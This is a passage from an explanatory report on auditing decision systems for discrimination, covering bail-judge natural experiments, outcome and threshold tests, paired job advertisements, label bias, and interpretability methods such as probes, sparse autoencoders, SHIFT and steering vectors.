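An auditor can check from the records whether the postcodes changed and whether incomes, savings and debts are similar on both sides of the new line. No record can prove that the event had no other route to the decision. (Economists call such an event an instrument, as in the instrumental-variable inequality.)

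In practice, the effect will rarely be all or nothing. For example, approvals in the transferred streets might fall from 80% to 62% after the change, while approvals in the streets that stay in postcode N fall from 80% to 77%. The 3-point fall presumably reflects something that affected everyone, such as a weaker economy. The other 15 points of the fall in the transferred streets are the effect of the new postcode, if approvals in both sets of streets would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

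A factory closure would be the opposite experiment, because it removes people's steady income without changing their postcode. It is a weaker one, however, because people who lose their jobs also spend their savings and fall behind on debts, so the auditor could not attribute a drop in approvals to income alone.

### Bail judges who differ in leniency

Natural experiments can also supply missing outcomes. The lender's repayment records cover only the people it approved. Bail records have the same gap, because only defendants whom a judge releases before trial can miss a court date or be arrested again. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) gets around this by using the rotation that assigns judges to cases in New York City.

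The data cover 595,186 cases between 2008 and 2013, with 367,434 defendants and 268 judges. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants. The legitimate factor in these decisions is the risk of misconduct, defined here as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Among released defendants, the misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The gap in release rates could therefore reflect a difference in risk, unequal treatment of people with the same risk, or both.

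Arnold and colleagues ask how often judges release white and black defendants who would behave in the same way if released. Let *r* be a group's release rate, *m* the share of its released members who commit misconduct, and μ the share of the whole group who would do so if the judge released everyone. Then:

- release rate among people who would commit misconduct = *r* × *m* / μ
- release rate among people who would not = *r* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − μ)

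The court records contain *r* and *m*, so μ is the only unknown. Judges in the same court at the same time receive cases almost at random, so μ is the same for all of them.

A judge who released everyone would reveal μ directly, since the misconduct rate among her released defendants would be the rate for the whole group. No such judge exists, but some release nearly everyone, and the researchers extrapolate from them. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct rates of 34%, 37% and 40% among the people they release, extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 43%.

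Under the researchers' preferred extrapolation, μ is 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for black defendants. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas to the citywide averages.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Misconduct among those released | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Estimated risk in the whole group | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Released, among those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |
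| Released, among those who would not | 86% | 82% |

Black defendants are less likely to be released than white defendants, both among those who would commit misconduct if released and among those who would not. Weighting the gaps in these two groups by how common misconduct is gives a disparity of just under 5 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues also adjust for the court and the time of the hearing, which reduces the raw gap in release rates from 7.2 to 6.8 points. They attribute 4.2 of those 6.8 points, or 62%, to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They estimate that 87% of the judges treat black defendants worse by this measure.

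The more familiar approach of comparing defendants with similar charges and criminal records can hide part of the disparity. If police have arrested black people more readily in the past, a judge who relies on arrest records reproduces that disparity, and an auditor who adjusts for the same records misses it. When Arnold and colleagues added such adjustments, their estimate shrank by 17%.

### How much the bail estimate depends on assumptions

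The conditions for a natural experiment apply here too. Judges' leniency has to affect release, and it does, since a defendant whose judge is 1 percentage point more lenient is 0.96 percentage points more likely to be released. Lenient and strict judges also have to receive similar defendants. Most defendant characteristics showed no significant relation to leniency, and a joint test did not reject random assignment, although it came fairly close to doing so for black defendants (*p* = 0.101).

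The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this assumption, but they consider it reasonable because bail judges make just one decision in a case, and other judges handle the trial and sentence.

The extrapolation also assumes that the curve continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. A straight line and a quadratic curve both give a disparity of 5.4 points, so 4.2 is the most cautious of the three estimates. Without extrapolation, the records show only that the risk among black defendants could be anywhere from 23.1%, if nobody in jail would have committed misconduct, to 53.6%, if everyone in jail would have.

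This range includes a risk at which the disparity disappears. If the estimate for white defendants is right, that risk is 51.6% among black defendants, which is 17 points above the white figure, a gap almost twice the largest that the researchers estimated. Using only evidence from judges who release about 90% of defendants narrows the possible disparity to between 4 and 7 points. An auditor who distrusts the extrapolation can report that range instead.

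### The same method applied to an algorithm

Judges can provide the natural experiment for an audit of an AI system even when they are not being audited themselves. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a model on the New York records to predict misconduct and recommend whom to release. The model did not receive race, ethnicity or sex. They set its cutoff so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released.

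The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for black defendants. To see how much of this gap could be due to risk, the researchers needed to know how the model treats people who would commit misconduct, including those whom judges had kept in jail. For each judge, they calculated the share of released defendants who both committed misconduct and were people whom the model would have released. They then extrapolated this share to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone and obtained 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for black defendants.

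Dividing these figures by each group's total risk shows that the model recommends release for 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the black ones. The disparity among people who would not commit misconduct is much smaller. Overall, the model recommends release at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so differences in risk explain only about a quarter of the original gap. A simpler model, similar to a widely used risk assessment tool, has a disparity of 6.7 points.

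Looking only at released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points. The missing outcomes made little difference here, but an auditor could not have known that without making the correction.

A test that changed the defendant's race would have found nothing, because race was not an input. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show where such a disparity comes from in models that add up weighted inputs. For each input *k*, let Γ<sub>*k*</sub> be the difference between black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and let β<sub>*k*</sub> be the weight that the model gives to the input. The disparity in risk scores is then:

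Δ = Σ over *k* of Γ<sub>*k*</sub>β<sub>*k*</sub>

Suppose black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who pose the same risk, and the model adds 4 points for each conviction. Convictions then raise black defendants' scores by an average of 2 points relative to those white defendants, for a reason unrelated to their future conduct. In the New York data, almost every input the researchers examined had an effect in the same direction, and a conventional model scored black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants of equal risk.

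Subtracting the Γ<sub>*k*</sub> from black defendants' inputs before training removes the disparity. Together with the correction for missing outcomes, it also reduced the model's mean squared error by 12.1%. But the subtraction requires the developer to use race explicitly, so Arnold and colleagues warn that it could expose the model's user to a claim of disparate treatment. Whoever sets the audit's standard has to decide whether this use of race is acceptable.

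The method needs decision-makers who differ in leniency and receive cases more or less at random. A lender might have met these conditions when loan officers made the decisions and took applications in turn. Once a single model decides every application, there are no lenient officers to extrapolate from. The auditor could instead use a period when the lender set a much lower cutoff, if the people who applied then were similar.

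### The outcome test and why it fails

Without random assignment, auditors often compare success rates. The economist Gary Becker proposed this outcome test so that auditors wouldn't need to know everything the decision-maker knew. Becker reasoned that if a bank holds everyone to the same standard, its borrowers should repay at the same rate in every group. A higher repayment rate among minority borrowers suggests that the bank lends only to exceptionally good minority applicants. For police searches, by contrast, a lower success rate in one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

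Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which the test fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell the higher-risk drivers from the lower-risk ones, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They therefore search only the higher-risk drivers, and find contraband on 75% of the white drivers and 50% of the black drivers they search.

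*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) points out that there is no discrimination in this example, because one threshold applies to everyone. The outcome test would still indicate that officers are biased against black drivers. The success rate is an average over all the people searched, so it depends on how far they are above the threshold as well as on where the threshold is. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

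Adding search rates to the comparison does not necessarily help. Simoiu and colleagues construct two cases with the same search rates and success rates but opposite patterns of discrimination.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold in Case A | 30% | 35% |
| Search threshold in Case B | 30% | 25% |

In Case A, officers search red drivers on weaker evidence. In Case B, they search blue drivers on weaker evidence, but blue drivers vary more in risk. Many blue drivers are clearly low-risk, which keeps their search rate down, and many others are clearly high-risk, which raises the success rate. The cases are observationally equivalent, so an auditor who knew only each group's search and success rates could not tell which group was facing discrimination.

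One solution is to estimate the thresholds themselves, as Simoiu and colleagues did with 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. For each group in each department, they had two observed rates and three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk and the spread of risk. Because two rates can't determine three unknowns, they assumed that risks follow a particular family of curves, and that group and department contribute separately to each curve. The estimated thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers.

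In Raleigh, two tests for police bias point in opposite directions. Officers there found contraband on 16% of the black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The estimated search thresholds were 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues favour the second result, though they admit that it is difficult to be sure. One reason they favour it is that officers may more often have seen contraband in plain view in black drivers' cars, which would raise the success rate of those searches.

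### Combining decision rates with success rates

Gaebler and Goel (2025) object in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that the estimated thresholds depend on the exact form of the assumed curves. Their alternative test reports discrimination against a group only if decision rates and success rates both indicate it. For loans, the group must have a lower approval rate, and its approved members must repay more often. They prove that such a finding is correct under a monotonicity condition, which requires the share of people at each risk level who belong to one group to steadily rise or steadily fall as risk increases.

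In the 10% example, the combined test gives the right answer if half of each group is high-risk, because officers then search both groups at the same rate and the test does not indicate discrimination. But it indicates discrimination against red drivers in both Case A and Case B, which is wrong in Case B. The theorem does not cover Case B because blue drivers are more common at both extremes of risk and less common in the middle. An auditor cannot discover this from search rates and success rates, so they still need other evidence about how risk is distributed.

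Gaebler and Goel offer some such evidence. They estimated risks in lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found that the condition held approximately in all four. In simulations based on these estimates, the combined test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that had been treated better.

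They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive at nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than black people. An inconclusive result does not rule out discrimination, because the test can miss it when it is moderate and the groups' average risks are far apart.

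Auditors still need to check for a double standard when an AI system has a single known cutoff, as Gaebler and Goel explain. If a bank's model underestimates how likely one group is to repay, a cutoff of 60% on the model's score might require a true chance of repaying of 70% from that group and 60% from everyone else.

An auditor with individual scores and repayment records can check for this by comparing borrowers just above the cutoff. These comparisons, called marginal outcome tests, avoid the problem of infra-marginality because they leave out borrowers far from the cutoff. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* shows that they can detect departures from accurate prediction, but not the use of race to make a prediction more accurate. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' Scenario I adds a point for one group and deducts one for the other, yet it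 would pass the test because its borrowers with equal scores repay at equal rates.

### Job advertisements in matched pairs

Sometimes an auditor controls only part of the input. Anyone can buy an advertisement on a social network, but the platform's algorithm chooses which users see it, using data about them that the buyer cannot see or change. An advertisement for a driving job may reach mostly men because the algorithm is biased or because more men have the required licence. The platform could use the second explanation as a legal defence.

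Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing advertisements for jobs that require the same qualifications. For example, two delivery companies might both require a driving licence, but one has mostly male drivers and the other mostly female. The auditor advertises both jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. If 60% of the people who see the first advertisement are men, compared with 45% for the second, neither a difference in who holds a licence nor the number of men and women online that day can explain the 15-point gap, because each would affect both advertisements equally.

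One audit of Facebook and LinkedIn used only features available to every user. It found a gender skew on Facebook beyond what differences in qualifications could legally justify, but found no such skew on LinkedIn.

A skew of this kind shows that the platform responds to something other than qualifications, but several mechanisms could produce it. The algorithm might have learned who usually works for each company, or it might be predicting who will click. Comparing a pair of advertisements also measures only the difference in who sees them. If a platform showed both driving jobs mainly to men, to the same extent, there would be no difference to measure, so the result for LinkedIn is weaker evidence than the result for Facebook.

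### When the model is understood but the target is in dispute

All of these methods measure decisions against some outcome or qualification that the auditor accepts as legitimate. Even when an audit establishes exactly what a model responds to, people who disagree about what the model should predict may still disagree about whether it is biased.

The standard example comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Isley, Gaebler and Goel write in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that predicting a patient's future spending as a stand-in for need can produce racial disparities, because white patients spend more on average than equally sick black patients.

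A hypothetical programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. Two patients are equally sick, but the model predicts $10,000 for the white patient and $8,000 for the black patient, so the programme accepts only the white patient. A year later, both predictions prove correct. An auditor with the complete code would confirm that the model responds to expected cost, does not use race, and is equally accurate for both groups. The auditor could not tell from these findings whether it is fair to select patients by cost.

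The answer depends on the programme's purpose. If the purpose is to help the sickest patients, cost is a poor measure of sickness and the disparity has no justification. An insurer might reply that the programme exists to reduce spending. Cost would then be the right target, and the dispute would be about whether the law or medical ethics allows care to be distributed on that basis. Both sides would benefit from data about the patients, rather than more data about the model, because a direct measure of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses, shows how many sick people each rule leaves out.

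### Labels that contain the bias

Cost was at least a real measurement, but many models learn from past human judgements, such as hiring decisions or ratings of applicants, which may already be biased. Suppose men's application scores at a university are 2 points higher on average than women's. Men may have been stronger applicants, or the evaluators may have favoured them by 2 points. A model trained on the scores would learn the same thing in either case. It would also look equally accurate on new scores from the same evaluators, so an ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

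Isley and colleagues studied how such a bias spreads by adding a known bias to real data. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then raised men's scores by *b* points on average, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores. Finally, they made the same application appear to come from a man or a woman and measured how much a model's prediction changed.

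The models did not receive the applicant's sex. They received text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document, here covering résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. The embeddings nevertheless revealed sex almost perfectly. The advantage that a model gave to a male version of an application followed a simple formula:

advantage = −0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912

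The value 0.912 is the average change in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when the researchers switch the signals of sex in an application. If it were zero, the model could not distinguish men from women, and the bias in the labels would have no effect on this measure. Because it is close to one, the model learns nearly all of the bias. The model gives men an advantage of about 1.2 points when *b* = 1 and about 3.9 points when *b* = 2.5. If the university had admitted the top 20% by predicted score, both the share of women and the average true score of the admitted students would have fallen, with the share of women almost zero at *b* = 2.5.

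A model can also show a bias that its labels do not contain. With unaltered scores, the model slightly favoured women (−0.67), but this bias practically vanished when the researchers gave it a broader set of features. They infer that the admissions officers had not favoured women and that the embeddings had missed something relevant to the scores.

Isley and colleagues reduced the inherited bias by replacing the embeddings with several hundred expert-written criteria, such as relevant coursework and work experience, which language models scored for each application. With these scores, the models admitted more women and stronger students overall. The remedy depends on the experts choosing criteria that matter for the degree and are not proxies for sex.

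Past decisions can also distort labels that seem objective. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and advised doctors to send asthma patients home. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care. The New York bail estimates may be distorted in a similar way, because their measure of misconduct includes new arrests. If police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, policing creates some of the difference in risk that the method accepts as legitimate.

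Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose comparing the effect of a protected characteristic on past human decisions with its effect on the algorithm's predictions. If being a woman lowered an applicant's chances by 5 percentage points when people decided and lowers them by 8 under the model, the model has added 3 points to the disadvantage. This helps a court decide how much responsibility lies with the choice to use an algorithm. But a difference of zero could mean either that neither the people nor the model is biased, or that the model has copied the people's bias exactly.

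## Can looking inside the model separate what behaviour cannot?

Models 1 and 3 make the same decision on every possible application, so an auditor cannot find out by altering inputs which of them the lender runs. An auditor with internal access can search the activations for Model 3's prediction of the applicant's group. Four methods are in common use, and each establishes something different.

| Method | What the auditor does | What a positive result establishes |
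|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to predict an attribute from the model's activations | The activations carry information about the attribute |
| Ablation | Switches off part of the network | The output depends on that part |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations in varying amounts | How strongly the output responds to that direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands | Which features, named from the texts that activate them, ablation or steering could test |

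### Information that a model has but does not use

A probe on Model 3's stored guess would correctly identify the group of 130 of the 200 applicants (70 members of group A in postcode N and 60 members of group B elsewhere). But a probe on Model 1's income signal would get the same 130 right, because the people with steady income are the same people who live in postcode N. Probing the two models on the audited records therefore can't distinguish them.

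Changing the activations can separate explanations that behaviour cannot. Reversing the income signal in Model 1 changes the decision. Reversing the stored guess in Model 3 makes the other branch run and changes the later activations, but the decision stays the same.

Large networks also hold information that has no effect where a probe finds it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe read this attribute best at layer 8, an early stage of the computation, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. The same change began to matter only near layer 36. An auditor who probed for an attribute, found it at layer 8 and switched it off there would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. (The experiment covered one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so the layer numbers will differ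 elsewhere.)

A model can also keep information about a group after it stops acting on that information. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. This reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions, but the model recognised the demographic associations of names as well as before. A probe that still detects race after a correction therefore does not prove that the correction failed.

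Removing the named features may also leave much of the information in place. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that detects deception in Qwen3-8B. Removing the autoencoder features that best matched the probe barely changed its predictions from the full activations, because most of the signal it used lay outside those features. If an auditor removes every feature labelled "race" and the decisions stay the same, the model may still be using race through something the autoencoder missed.

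### Classifiers that agree on all the available data

Samuel Marks, co-author of the hiring study with Karvonen, turned the auditor's difficulty into a formal problem in 2024. Let *D* be all the inputs a classifier will face, and let *D*<sub>a</sub> be the ambiguous part, where the intended cue and the unintended one coincide. Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on *D*<sub>a</sub> if

*C*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *C*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) for every *x* in *D*<sub>a</sub>

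The auditor must say which classifier is more accurate on *D*, using examples from *D*<sub>a</sub> and the classifiers' activations. In the hard form, the auditor has no classification data from outside *D*<sub>a</sub>. In the relaxed form, the auditor also sees inputs from outside *D*<sub>a</sub>, but not their correct answers. Both forms allow general text, such as a language model's pretraining data.

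For the lender, *D*<sub>a</sub> is the 200 records. The relaxed form would add an application with a steady income and a different postcode, without a label for whether that applicant should get the loan. An auditor who knows that income is a legitimate factor and postcode is not could then submit the application to both models. Internal access matters most when nobody can write an input that would distinguish the two explanations.

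In Marks's example of such a case, one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and the other by whether intelligent people believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can check, and no human can supply the correct label for the rest.

### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and several colleagues solved a simple instance of the hard form with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They used short professional biographies and a small language model, Pythia-70M. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession coincided completely. The experiment had five steps:

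1. Train a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell the professors from the nurses in the ambiguous set.
2. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to its accuracy on that set. There were 67.
3. Look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers judged that 55 features concerned gender.
4. Set those 55 features to zero.
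5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous set with the features still off.

The researchers then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, a classifier that used only gender would score 100% on gender and 50% on profession. The original scored 87% on gender and 62% on profession, so it had mostly learned gender. After step 4, it scored 89% on profession, and its score on gender fell to 54%, close to chance. After step 5, it scored 93% on profession, as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

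Step 4 provides the evidence for an audit because it shows that the original classifier depended on gender features. Step 5 repairs the classifier. The repair works with biased records because the classifier can no longer use the gender features and has to learn from the remaining ones.

### Did naming the features use forbidden evidence?

One reader objected that SHIFT had not really solved the hard form. The researchers had used a large collection of general text to train the autoencoders and name the features, and that text presumably mentions female professors and male nurses. If those examples made the features recognisable, the method had used inputs for which the two explanations predict different decisions, which only the relaxed form allows.

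Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough. An auditor could see from the biographies of nurses that some features respond only to female pronouns. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks called that "a bit of a crazy" hypothesis. Marks conceded that such hypotheses might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

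The reply is persuasive for pronouns, but it relies on a judgement about which features a network is likely to form. Like Koopmans's assumption about rainfall, that judgement comes from outside the data. In the example about truth, the auditor has no comparable judgement. A feature for "true" and a feature for "what intelligent people believe" would respond to the same checkable statements, and Marks expects the naming step to fail completely in this case.

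### An easy test, repeated on larger models

The biographies may also have been too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that 10 of the 55 features lie immediately after the embedding, the step that turns each word into numbers, before the model has combined any words. Removing only these 10 raised accuracy on profession to 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. A classifier trained on the biased biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mr" deleted scored 93.7% without an autoencoder.

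The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, and leaves open whether the method works on harder problems. Deleting words requires the auditor to already suspect gender, whereas someone inspecting influential features might discover a cue nobody had thought of.

Researchers have since repeated SHIFT on larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran it on Gemma-2-2B and on Gemma-2-9B, which has more than 100 times as many weights as Pythia-70M. The last column of the table applies a score from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that automates the method to compare autoencoders:

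score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

| Model | Original | Features removed | Removed and retrained | Trained on balanced data | Score for removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 72.8% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 77.1% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 0.25 |

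On the larger models, removal alone improves accuracy on profession much less. It still eliminates the classifier's dependence on gender, since the gender score of Gemma-2-9B falls from 78.2% to 52.8%. The removal apparently also disrupts the classifier's use of profession, which retraining restores. An auditor who judged the removal only by accuracy on profession would underestimate how much it reduced the dependence on gender.

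These runs show that SHIFT works on a model with nine billion weights, but they use the same easy biographies. A simpler method, which trains a probe on a few autoencoder features, reached 95.0% on Gemma-2-9B, a point below SHIFT. Yin and colleagues' own method ranks features by regression instead of intervening on each one. It reached 96.9% after retraining and took about two minutes to select and remove features, compared with 15 for SHIFT.

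### Measuring the response to gender and race

SHIFT shows that a classifier depends on gender, but a regulator may also want to know how much. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, measure this by strengthening or weakening a concept inside a language model without changing the text of the application.

They first find a direction **u**, of length 1, along which the activations differ between, say, masculine and feminine texts. Each text counts in proportion to how strongly the model itself associates it with one side. If **h** is the activation for an application and **h**<sub>0</sub> is the average activation for neutral texts, the steered activation is:

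**h**′ = **h** − ρ**u** + λ*k***u**, where ρ = (**h** − **h**<sub>0</sub>) · **u**

Subtracting ρ**u** removes the gender signal already in the application, much like the correction by Karvonen and Marks. The last term, *k***u**, is the steering vector, and λ sets how much of it to add. The researchers choose the scale *k* so that values of λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) cover roughly the range of signals in a separate set of gendered texts. They run each application with λ in steps of 0.2, fit a straight line to the outputs, and take its slope as the model's sensitivity.

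For example, if the predicted rate of bad credit is 45% at λ = −1, 40% at λ = 0 and 35% at λ = 1, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ. An audit that forbids the use of gender would require the magnitude of the slope for gender to be below some threshold, and one that requires the use of income could set a minimum magnitude for the income slope.

The slope measures the change from neutral to one end, whereas an input test measures the gap between two groups, so the two are not quite on the same scale. In the example, the two ends differ by 10 points.

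Cyberey and colleagues tested general language models with seven or eight billion weights, and versions adapted to law, finance and medicine, on four simulated tasks:

- Judicial: convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life imprisonment and death, when the only evidence is something the defendant said. Each statement exists in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, two dialects.
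- Credit: rate 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks.
- Admissions: decide whether a university should admit an applicant, given a first name, grades, activities and recommendation letters.
- Medical: answer exam questions about patients of different sexes and ethnicities.

In admissions and medicine, input tests and steering both showed little bias for most models, so steering does not always indicate a large bias. In the other two tasks, the two methods sometimes gave very different results. Changing the stated gender of loan applicants altered Llama-3.1-8B's predicted rate of bad credit by only 0.7 points, but the slope under steering was −5.1. For Saul-7B, a model adapted to legal texts, changing the defendant's dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points, but steering towards the black racial concept gave a slope of 19.7.

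### When stated race and implied race give opposite answers

Input tests also gave conflicting results. Cyberey and colleagues repeated the judicial task with the defendant's race stated outright. They also built a second steering vector from texts in which people wrote as themselves and as members of another race. The table shows the effect on convictions in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions of black defendants.

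| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, from dialect texts | Steering, from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

When the text stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted black defendants less often than white ones. When steering increased the black racial signal, all four convicted more often. Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between the two input tests as evidence that such tests are unreliable, and note that the effects of the two steering vectors always have the same direction.

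However, the results for stated race are real behaviour. If court files name the defendant's race, the models will favour black defendants, whatever the steering slope. Steering may give a different result because developers trained the models to react to explicit mentions of race, and steering bypasses this reaction. Or the steering vectors may carry something besides race, such as informal speech or a stereotype. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

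The sizes are also less stable than the directions. Saul-7B's slope is four times larger with one vector than with the other, which the researchers attribute to differences in layer and scaling. An auditor could defend the claim that Saul-7B responds to this direction, but not the 20-point figure.

### Checking the steering results

To test whether the slopes reflect a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender in the loan applications with first names. They ordered the names by the share of girls among American babies given each name. A name's position along the gender direction correlated with this share at 0.70 to 0.82, so the direction does track gender.

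Names revealed much of the bias that stating the gender had not. When the researchers excluded only the most ambiguous names, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was −0.5 points. When they kept only names at the two extremes, it was −4.3, close to the slope of −5.1. For Fin-Llama3, a finance model, stating the gender gave a gap of +1.1, but the extreme names gave −1.8, the same direction as the slope of −3.7.

This is the best evidence that steering found something that ordinary inputs can trigger. Its one weakness is that Llama's gap shrank to −1.3 when slightly less extreme names were included. Names used by only one sex may differ from other names in age or ethnic origin, which may explain part of the jump.

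Another check asked whether steering had disturbed other information, such as credit history. For each input *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, the researchers calculated the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output *y* that the input explains alone:

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = Var(E[*y* | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>]) / Var(*y*)

Steering changed the indices of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. Under steering, the model therefore still weighed the other inputs as before. But the check can't confirm that the steering vector represents gender. A vector for social class that lowered every applicant's predicted risk by five points would also leave every index unchanged, because adding a constant to all the outputs doesn't change their variance.

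### Does steering reveal a dependence or create one?

Steering can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example in which this produces a misleading result. A network receives four activations, *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>, and passes them to three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

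- unit 1: 0.75*h*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25*h*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5*h*<sub>4</sub> − 0.5
- unit 2: *h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5
- unit 3: *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>4</sub>

The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Two natural inputs belong to class A and two to class B. Steering adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the inputs from class B.

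| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both inputs into class A, as an auditor would expect if they had found how the network recognises that class. But in the fifth row the result comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. If the auditor moves that row's activation to the nearest point between the two natural members of class A, the total falls back to zero.

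Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention push the activations of real networks outside their natural range. This shift is harmless if it does not affect later computations, but an intervention that looks harmless in one context can change the output in another. They recommend reporting how far the activations have moved and repeating the test in several contexts.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a control to rule out general disruption as the explanation for its result. It intervened at two neighbouring positions in a text and moved the activations about equally far from their natural values, but only one position had a marked effect on the confidence that the model expressed. An auditor of a lending model could similarly steer along random directions of the same length as the one being tested and check that the decisions barely change.

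Cyberey and colleagues limit their steering strength to the range they found in gendered texts. They acknowledge that this range may not match the inputs of a real audit. Loan applications may contain far weaker signals of gender than sentences written to display stereotypes. If the response is linear, the gap between groups in normal use is roughly the slope times the distance between their real applications on the λ scale. With a slope of −5 and a distance of 0.2, the gap would be 1 point. This could explain why a model with a steep slope shows little bias in an ordinary input test.

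An auditor can test whether a dependence operates in normal use by removing the direction while the model processes real, unaltered applications and checking whether the gap between groups shrinks. The result may differ from what steering suggests. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found features related to race in a model that reads clinical notes, and steering the model to make a patient "more Black" raised the predicted risk of belligerence. Switching such features off reduced bias in simplified tasks but worked less well in realistic ones. These features can therefore affect the model's predictions, but they may not account for much of the bias in everyday use.

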